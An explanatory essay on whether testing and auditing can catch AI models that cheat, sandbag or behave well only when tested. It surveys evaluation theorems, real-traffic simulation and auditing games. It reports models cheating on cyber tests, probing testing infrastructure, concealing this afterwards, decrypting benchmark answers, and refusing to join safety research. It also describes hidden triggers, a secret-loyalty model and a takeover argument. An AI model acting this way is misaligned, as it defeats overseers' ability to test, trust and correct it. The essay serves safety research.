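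For long tasks, the case for reading the model's reasoning is still strong. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where a bad action is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, their reasoning about it remained transparent. The non-profit evaluator METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with the reasoning. A campaign that takes a model several days will also leave far more text than a single bad answer. But the boundary between "short" and "long" moved from about 6 minutes to about 40 with a single model, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

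### Scores that are too high

Cheating makes a test score misleading even if the model hides nothing. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Nobody told the models to cheat, but every model in the analysis tried to at least some of the time.

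Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked computers that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, and some probed the testing software in case it leaked the answer. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model persisted, writing and running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the institute believes the attempt could have worked against a less secure system.

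More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. The institute takes this to mean that training details matter a good deal. That leaves some hope that developers can train models not to cheat, though they have had more than a year to do so since cheating was first reported in frontier models.

When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning was a poor guide too. Models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it, and Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any before cheating. In other cases, a model asked in its reasoning whether its plan would count as cheating, then went ahead anyway.

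The institute used another language model to read the full record of each run and flag cheating, after testing it on examples that people had found by hand. This monitor can miss cases, so the counts are lower bounds. For the institute's published capability results, staff also read the records themselves, and they know of no successful cheating in those results. Manual review takes more expert time per test and can still leave a result unreliable. The institute cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

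A model that recognises an evaluation can cheat on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, and decrypted its answers. An inflated score like this is a serious problem for a company that wants to know whether the model can do research. It is less of a problem for a regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because a score that overstates what the model can do is less likely to hide one, and finding and decrypting an answer key is itself some evidence of ability.

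### Scores that are too low

The regulator's main worry is sandbagging, because a model that hides a dangerous ability would pass the test meant to catch it. The best public evidence is fairly reassuring, though it is getting old. UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers told them to, but it had no evidence yet of any model trying to do so spontaneously. Researchers have since had to build sandbagging into models to practise detecting it.

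In a related study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research, but a refusal is visible in the output, so an evaluator can record it.

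Training also gives us a reason to expect cheating before sandbagging. It mostly rewards models for succeeding at tasks, so it reinforces succeeding by any means, including cheating, while failing on purpose normally lowers a model's reward. This fits the record so far, in which every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it and none of those in the trends report is known to have sandbagged unprompted. The argument is weaker for a model that has learned that it shouldn't display certain abilities, since training could then reward poor performance on the questions evaluators care about.

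A finding of "no evidence" is more informative about cheating than about deliberate failure. Cheating leaves traces that a reviewer can find in the record, such as a web search or an attack on the wrong computer. A model that fails on purpose without writing anything about it gives the same wrong answer as a model that doesn't know the right one. In 2025 an evaluator could reasonably expect that a model would have to write down at least part of its plan to underperform on a difficult test. The models in the trends report came out no later than October 2025, before GPT-6 Astra raised the limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. To find out whether a model like Astra has failed on purpose, an evaluator needs evidence of what it could have done, which the failed answers don't provide.

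## Can more testing expose a model that behaves well only when tested?

Suppose one coding agent never leaks passwords from the projects it works on. A second behaves identically, except that when a project's history goes back more than five years, it copies any passwords it finds to an outside server. Evaluators usually build test projects from scratch, so only one test in 1,000 includes a history that long, whereas half of the customers' projects have one. The second agent doesn't need to recognize tests to behave better in them, because it responds to a feature that is rare in tests and common in use.

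A test without that feature gives the same result for both agents, so it can't distinguish them. If a share ε of the tests include the feature, the chance that *m* independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that when ε = 0.001, a tester meets the feature after 1,000 tests on average and needs 2,996 tests for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. The rule of three gives about the same number, so the cost is again about $5,500.

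So a modest amount of extra testing does expose the second agent, as long as the feature sometimes appears in tests. The next table shows what happens as the feature becomes rarer. It assumes that the tester starts with a 1 per cent probability that the agent is the second kind, and that the agent behaves well in every test.

| Share of tests with the feature | Suspicion left after 3,000 tests | Suspicion left after 3 million tests |
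|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.97% | practically none |
| 1 in a million | 0.997% | 0.05% |
| None | 1% | 1% |

The bottom row shows the limit that doubt about the tests puts on how low any failure bound can go. The rows above it show that this limit can fall, but only if some of the tests contain whatever triggers the bad behaviour.

A tester who guessed the feature could build a project with an old history and catch the agent in one run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this advantage. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test draws harmful behaviour from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean result then carries

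|log₂((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))|

bits of evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones yields 3.17 bits in a single trial. A benchmark that draws harm from the unsafe model once in 1,000 prompts, and from the acceptable one half as often, needs about 4,400 prompts to match it. When *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal, as they are for the two agents on every project with a short history, the result carries no evidence at all.

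Kaur also considers a model that detects once that it is being tested and then follows a single policy throughout. All the results depend on that one decision, so they are not independent trials. If the model has only two policies to choose from, a test suite of any size can provide at most one bit of information about the model.

### What Srivastava proves

Srivastava turns the example into a set of theorems. Let δ be the share of real uses that include the triggering feature, and *L* the difference in average harm between inputs with the feature and inputs without it. For the coding agents, δ is 0.5 and *L* is 1. The tester sees only outputs and can't sample from real use. The unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one when the feature is absent.

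The first theorem concerns a tester who draws *m* tests at random. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the harm rate in use, there is a model for which the average error is at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With 100 tests of the coding agents, Srivastava's bound is about 11 percentage points. It holds because, nine times out of ten, all 100 tests miss the feature and the tester gets the same record from either agent. The agents' true leak rates are 0 and 50 per cent, so one estimate can't be close to both. Even the best compromise, 25 per cent, is off by 25 points for either agent, so the bound understates the difficulty if anything.

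A cleverer tester chooses each test based on the earlier answers. For the second theorem, Srivastava uses a randomly chosen hash function to scatter the trigger over the inputs. The function scrambles the inputs, so the tester's past results don't reveal where the trigger is. Every input then has the same chance ε of setting off the bad behaviour, however the tester picks it. The error is at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

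This second bound is far weaker because it contains ε where the first has δ. For the same 100 tests, it guarantees an error of only about 0.02 percentage points, some 500 times less than the first. A trigger scattered at random is just as rare in use as in tests, so missing it does little harm on average. The theorem therefore does not show that a determined tester must miss a feature that is rare in tests but common in use.

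Srivastava restores the gap with cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the first half of its input is the function's output for the second half. A tester who guesses will practically never find such a pair, while somebody with the key can attach one to every real request. Here ε is almost zero and δ is 1. This works only if the tester cannot compute the function. As Srivastava acknowledges, a tester who could compute it would be able to choose any second half, calculate the first and trigger the behaviour at once. The theorem describes sabotage by someone who also controls the model's inputs after release, which is a serious risk but a different one from a model that has learned to tell tests from real use.

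The last theorem covers a white-box tester, who has a probe that detects whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right with probability α₀ when the trigger is off and α₁ when it is on, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the harm rate to within *e*, with a chance η of being wrong, it is enough to collect

(18/(γ²*e*²)) ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and as many from tests. The important words there are "from real use". Srivastava gives the white-box tester something that the black-box tester was forbidden to have, and it makes most of the difference. With a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time, an error of five percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the formula asks for about 62,000 samples. A black-box tester with access to real use could simply count the failures, and a standard inequality puts the number needed at 738. The larger figure is a sufficient number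 and probably far from the smallest, so it doesn't show that probes are wasteful. It does mean that the theorems are mainly about access to real use, and much less about access to the internals.

Srivastava also extends the bounds to triggers whose effects are only partly visible in the outputs, but the proof as written doesn't establish this extension. The extension assumes that the outputs differ by at least a certain amount, while the proof assumes that they differ by at most that amount. The first theorem doesn't depend on the extension. Srivastava says that all the lower bounds concern worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models have any hidden behavior.

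### Two models, one record

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting tests. The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour may depend on information correlated with being tested, and that there are two possible models that behave identically in every interaction the evaluator could observe but differently elsewhere. No test of behaviour can then tell the two models apart, however it judges the records. At each step of each observed interaction, both models give every action the same probability, so they produce the same records equally often.

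The third assumption nearly amounts to the conclusion. The same theorem applies to a pocket calculator, which might add correctly for every pair of numbers anyone has tried but wrongly for a pair nobody has tried. People trust calculators because they know how engineers build them. The theorem is worrying only if a trained network could plausibly behave well on the inputs people have tried and badly on others, and Santos-Grueiro offers two demonstrations that it could.

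One example is a simulated game in which an agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. In tests, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava everywhere. A second agent uses the guardrails as a cue and takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. Over 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second agent 0.008 per cent. In use, the robust agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second agent 48 per cent.

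The other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. Santos-Grueiro trained it on about 1,500 examples to return one label when its opening instructions announced an evaluation and a different label when they announced deployment. On new prompts with the same instructions, it returned the correct label every time. So a short run of ordinary training can teach a model to behave differently when told it is being evaluated, and training can't be relied on to prevent this.

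But a tester who varied the wording of the test would have noticed something odd about this model, which repeating the original test would not have revealed. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning, only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 outputs were correct, and about two-thirds were in neither of the expected formats. The model returned the deployment label just once in 1,440 attempts.

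Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that is more useful to testers. If *I* measures how much the context reveals about whether the model is in a test or in use, the model's behaviour in the two settings can differ by at most √(2*I*). A companion paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), measures the same information over a whole interaction. More simply, if the best possible judge can sort an even mixture of test and real contexts with accuracy *a*, the frequency of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most 2*a* − 1. If the judge is right 55 per cent of the time, the limit is ten percentage points. Testers who can't read a model's intentions can therefore still limit how differently it behaves in tests and in use by making the two harder to tell apart.

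### Volkswagen's road tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran their pollution controls fully only when tested. To approve a diesel car, US regulators ran it on rollers in a laboratory, following fixed schedules of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected these tests by monitoring signals such as steering, speed, running time and air pressure, and it turned the pollution controls down on the road. The cars would have kept passing however many times the laboratory repeated its test.

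In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. Press accounts put the grant for the study at between $50,000 and $70,000. The researchers didn't examine the software or need to know how the car recognised a test, because driving on a road was enough to avoid test conditions.

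The road tests exposed a discrepancy but not its cause. The university published its results in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems until September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval for its next models. In 2017 researchers in Germany and California published an analysis of the software, showing how it compared a drive with the official test schedules and what it then changed in the engine. They had copies of the software and technical documents describing the engine controller. They then wrote a program to look for the same kind of device in about 900 software versions, and it flagged more than 400. The cost of this work doesn't seem to be public, but most of the expert effort went into understanding the first few versions, after which the program could check the rest.

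Testing the cars from the outside was the cheaper way to show that they broke the emissions limit on the road, but somebody had to read the code to find out why they did and which other cars had the same device.

Both methods are harder to apply to a trained model than to a Volkswagen. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch as explicit conditions that another engineer could find. A neural network has no such lines of code, and analysts may miss a hidden trigger even when they have all the weights. Instruments could show whether a car exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, but no instrument measures whether an agent's advice was subtly dishonest. The car's software also checked only for a short list of known test schedules and couldn't detect the equipment in the boot, whereas a language model reads everything in a task and might recognise a new kind of test.

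### Tests drawn from real traffic

For a chatbot, the test closest to real use is one that reuses what people have really asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT. The researchers took a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

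In Srivastava's terms, this makes ε almost equal to δ. If the evaluators of the two coding agents drew their tests from customers' projects, half of the tests would include an old history, without the evaluators having to guess which feature mattered. Five tests would then have a 97 per cent chance of including one, compared with the 2,996 otherwise needed for a 95 per cent chance.

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. The actual rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the forecasts. That is accurate enough to catch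 a large change, though for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to the choice of conversations. Engineers can probably reduce such errors.

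The simulated conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional tests as tests, but few of those from real or simulated use. Other developers have begun to make similar comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use, and finds similar rates except in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

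Agents are harder to test in this way because they act on files and networks, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no extra information, a judge shown a simulated run and a real one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, the limit of 2*a* − 1 holds only for the best possible judge, and the judge here was GPT-5.4. A later model might spot differences that it missed.

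Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An outsider can therefore run a less accurate version of the same test, at least for chat.

Sampling real traffic removes the gap between ε and δ but doesn't help with failures that are rare in both. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with tools or permissions that no earlier model had. Souly and colleagues point out a related problem with sabotage tests. They built some of their tests from real coding tasks at their own institute, so these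 look like ordinary work. But many of the actions they worry about are possible only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the setting.

### When the stakes are real

An older argument by Nate Soares of MIRI centres on that difficulty. He distinguishes three reasons people might trust a powerful AI system before they launch it. They may be able to check its output, for example by reviewing a plan and confirming it is safe to carry out. They may understand its thinking well enough to know that it never considered anything harmful, even if they can't predict exactly what it will do. Or they may have ample precedent, because the system has done many similar tasks and its developers have trained out the problems that appeared.

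Soares asks for only 50 per cent confidence, far less than a proof. For a system able to transform the world, he doubts that checking its plan, understanding its thinking or relying on precedent can provide even that. Nobody could check a plan that consisted of DNA sequences for an unfamiliar kind of factory. Developers train networks instead of designing them, so they understand little of how the networks think. Soares argues that precedent fails because a system clever enough to transform the world is clever enough to know when the stakes are real. If it wanted to seize power, it would have good reason to behave well in every trial where an attempt would fail. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague at MIRI, compare this to testing a future dictator by giving him pretend powers over a town whose residents can still throw him out.

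The theorems apply fully to a model that behaves well only when tested. A real chance of success triggers the bad behaviour, and developers can't safely include one in a test. They can't sample it from traffic either, because the first real example might be the disaster. Neither way of lowering the floor is available, so more of the usual tests won't reduce the suspicion.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, goes further and expects many chances to fail and recover. On this view, no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need enormous amounts of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far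 followed smoothly from their predecessors. Soares instead assumes that an early system could gain such an advantage, and admits to having trouble picturing a slower path. Much of the disagreement is about whether that will happen, and testing today's models can't settle it.

People who expect gradual progress also argue that a hidden aim would have to stay hidden through many generations of models, each with more responsibility than the last. Models that still make mistakes at everything else would have to conceal the aim without making any. This is a good argument against a long-running plot, but a weaker one against a model that has never misbehaved because it has never had a chance of succeeding. Such a model would have a clean record without trying to conceal anything.

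Models do get smaller opportunities to misbehave in ordinary work, however, and some take them. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks after a series of incidents. The company turned the failures into tests and found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. Here precedent worked as Christiano would expect, because people noticed the failures in time to correct them. But this evidence comes from models that still fail visibly when the stakes are low. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models "aren't really superhuman yet". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans.

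## Do auditors find hidden behaviour faster with access to the internals?

Nobody can mark an auditor's report on a frontier model as right or wrong, because nobody knows how the model would behave in every situation. Researchers therefore practise on ordinary models that they have trained to have an unwanted behaviour. They call these model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what the behaviour is try to find it. If some can look inside the model and others can only talk to it, the difference in their results shows how much the extra access helps.

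Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025 with a model trained to have a hidden objective, and three of the four teams of human investigators found it. Once a team has learned the answer, it can't play again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by Bricken, Wang and colleagues, describes an AI agent that played in place of the teams. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13 per cent of its runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. But the agent had all its tools at once, so these figures don't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

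### Fifty-six models, one tool at a time

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the tools separately. They made model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, covering 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only when the right subject comes up. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a lighter method or a more thorough one. They made one model for each combination, 56 in all.

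The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the real behaviour. The investigator ran 16 times on each target model, or 896 times for each tool.

The black-box tools gave the agent unusual ways to prompt the target. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, it had the target write the user's side of the conversation. With text completion, it gave the target plain text to continue instead of a conversation. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent received all the replies. The agent could also read transcripts from Petri, an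 automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour.

One white-box tool, steering, adds a chosen direction to the target's activations, such as one meant to make the target more honest. Another, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens shows which words the target would favour if its computation stopped at a middle layer. The last white-box tool lists features from a sparse autoencoder.

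| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour | Investigator's tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 70,000 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% | 81,000 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | 48,000 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | 47,000 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | 43,000 |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% | 112,000 |

The last column divides 25,000 tokens by the success rate. It leaves out the text that the helper model and the target wrote, and the cost of building each tool. Leaving out the building cost favours sparse autoencoders in particular, because the company Goodfire had already trained and published one for this Llama model. An auditor of a new frontier model would have to pay for that training or persuade the developer to do it.

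White-box tools helped only on the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the lighter training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. Honesty steering was 11 points worse than chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. White-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the lighter training. On models with the more thorough training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points. Averaged over all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

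Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest models, but some of that success is probably due to how the researchers trained them. A model that has just trained on thousands of documents about its own quirk may well produce another such document when given plain text to continue. Few models with real flaws will have trained on documents describing those flaws. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and more thoroughly, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

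The design put most of the white-box tools at a disadvantage too. Apart from steering, they returned a fixed analysis of the target's activations on 50 general prompts. The agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to look for, but it couldn't use these white-box tools to test a specific suspicion. If a behaviour appears only in a particular context, activations from general prompts may contain little trace of it.

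Sparse autoencoder features sometimes gave the agent enough information to find the hidden behaviour. One such behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which included features related to regulation and criticism of government. The agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which uses activations.

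### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. Some tools passed this check but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never used the plain text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding helped because it produced varied prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

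Other tools misled the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted flaw. Honesty steering made some targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up the false confession after noticing that the steered and unsteered answers differed.

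Auditing agents can have good evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder's features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue only if you already know about the cheating. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misinterpreted black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described another model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, agents mistook it for flattery.

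A more capable investigator should have fewer of these problems, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. The tools could therefore rank differently with a 2026 frontier model as the investigator.

The ranking also depends on how well somebody built each tool. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, made a better version of honesty steering, the worst tool in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues had computed their direction from a single pair of answers, one honest and one dishonest, and added it to every token. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios and corrected only the tokens that looked dishonest. If *h* is a token's activations, *v* the honesty direction and *m* the boundary between honest and dishonest, one of their methods replaces *h* with

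*h* + (*s* − *h*·*v*)*v* whenever *h*·*v* < *m*,

where *s* is a typical honest value. Tokens already on the honest side stay as they are. This doubled the rate at which hidden behaviours on AuditBench came to light. A poor score for a white-box tool may therefore reflect a crude first version more than the value of the access.

### Flaws that show in the outputs

Researchers can't confirm that they have planted a behaviour unless they see it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and a flaw that appeared in none of them would have looked like failed training. Every model in such a benchmark therefore misbehaves visibly in some known situation, which gives black-box tools something to find.

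Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to know something, act on it and deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and a third answered as though it knew the user's gender. A small auditor model then tried to guess each secret. When it questioned the models directly, prefilling and user sampling let it guess the coded instructions and the user's gender correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. White-box tools also improved on reading the answers alone, but by less than prefilling and user sampling did.

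The weaker result arose because a model can refuse to discuss a secret without recalling it, so the activations behind a refusal may not contain the secret. On ordinary questions that required the model to use its secret knowledge, the white-box readouts improved the auditor's guesses substantially. Prefilling takes one more reply from the model, whereas Cywiński and colleagues had to choose base models that already had public sparse autoencoders. They acknowledge that an ordinary long conversation might also have uncovered the secrets, since their auditor saw only one exchange at a time.

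*Pando* (Zhong et al., 2026) tested how much auditing a model depends on whether the model explains its decisions. The study trained 720 models to apply hidden decision rules, such as a rule for deciding whether to buy a car based on ten facts about it. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave false explanations and some gave none. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model was at least as good a way to predict its decisions as any white-box method.

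Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found a similar pattern in medical models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They gave versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They trained only the final answers, so the written reasoning came from the original model's habits. An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models three times each. With black-box access, the agent did better on models whose reasoning mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). White-box tools helped with the race bias, but steering made the agent's reports worse for the age bias.

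An auditor can expect to do well from the outside when the flaw shows in the model's output, but a flaw that rarely appears is much harder to find this way. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that served one party's interests in narrow circumstances, which black-box audits missed unless the auditors knew which party it was. An auditor would most like to read the internals in a case like this, but a failed black-box audit doesn't prove that a white-box one would have succeeded.

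### Traces that training leaves behind

White-box tools have had their best results against models with one narrow round of extra training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models. They ran each one, and the version from before the extra training, on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

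δ = mean(*h*_after − *h*_before),

where *h* is the activations at the middle layer. They then translated this difference into words and also added it back into the model to see what it would write. One model, trained on false facts about baking, had differences that translated into words about cookery, although the web texts had nothing to do with food.

An investigator agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models, using at most five exchanges with each. An agent without it managed 39 per cent with 50 exchanges, or about 128 exchanges per success compared with 5.5. Computing the differences takes little work because only the first five tokens of each text matter. With the differences and no exchanges, the agent still identified the purpose for 82 per cent of the models.

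This large saving comes mainly from how the researchers made the models. When every training example concerns the same subject, the network can improve its predictions by keeping that subject active all the time, and Minder and colleagues detected this constant signal. The signal shrank when they mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training examples. When they mixed in equal amounts, none of their agents could reliably identify even the broad purpose. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

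Cywiński and colleagues had run into the same problem. In an early draft of their paper, white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word. The advantage disappeared after the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

A second practical obstacle for outside auditors is that the method requires a copy of the model from before the training in question. Developers keep such copies, but outsiders can't make the comparison if a company releases only the finished model.

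Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made 61 small models with seven training techniques to measure how much the technique affects interpretability. They found that the same interpretability tools could work well on one model and badly on another with the same behaviour. The differences remained after allowing for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. Models that acquired the behaviour during training that was closer to a developer's normal process were often harder to interpret than those that acquired it in a separate step at the end.

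Wang and colleagues found that the training can also damage models in ways that distort the comparison. Some organisms that reliably showed their planted behaviour had become so poor at conversation that they repeated themselves, and some of the *Pando* models gave no reasons when asked for them. Black-box questioning can't work on a model that has lost the ability to explain itself, but most frontier models still have that ability. When the researchers retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method, the models recovered much of their normal ability.

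It's not yet clear how to make a realistic model organism. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without a specific need, because it made the written reasoning less like the original model's in all six of their comparisons, and their medical models had almost no readable traces to remove. They prefer to average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

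*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*_original + *q W*_trained.

In one model with the age bias, the bias stayed as strong as before down to *q* = 0.8, while the model moved closer to its original behaviour in other respects.

More realistic models aren't always harder to study with white-box methods. When Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general ability. Among their own medical models, the ones with higher medical accuracy revealed more of the race bias, but the ones that were better at conversation revealed less of the gender bias.

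Planted flaws are too easy to find from both the outside and the inside, because they show in the model's behaviour and narrow training leaves traces in its internals. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the ranking of black-box and white-box tools on AuditBench is weak evidence of how they would rank on a frontier model whose flaw arose by accident in ordinary training. The tool-to-agent gap is more likely to apply to such a model, because an investigator can ignore or misread good evidence however the flaw arose.

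### Innocent models and false alarms

AuditBench also doesn't measure the effects of false alarms, because every model in it has a planted flaw and an investigator can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and each false alarm wastes time or delays a harmless model. To measure these effects, a game has to include models without hidden flaws.

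Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models for an opposing "blue team" of similar size to audit. Two models hid some of their ability by imitating a weaker model, and the other three were benign. The red team also gave some models, including benign ones, odd habits such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

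In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes trained to detect deception, but was right about only one of the five models. It suspected all three benign models and wrote that it was confident only one model should be deployed, which was in fact sandbagging. One of the suspected models was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted point of comparison, padded to look larger. The team put the probability that this copy was sandbagging at 95 per cent, because it did worse than the team expected of a model of its apparent size. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules required high ones to win.

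For the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It got two of the five right, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the whole investigation would have cost $24,000. The exact score matters little with so few models, but the method was clearly not reliable.

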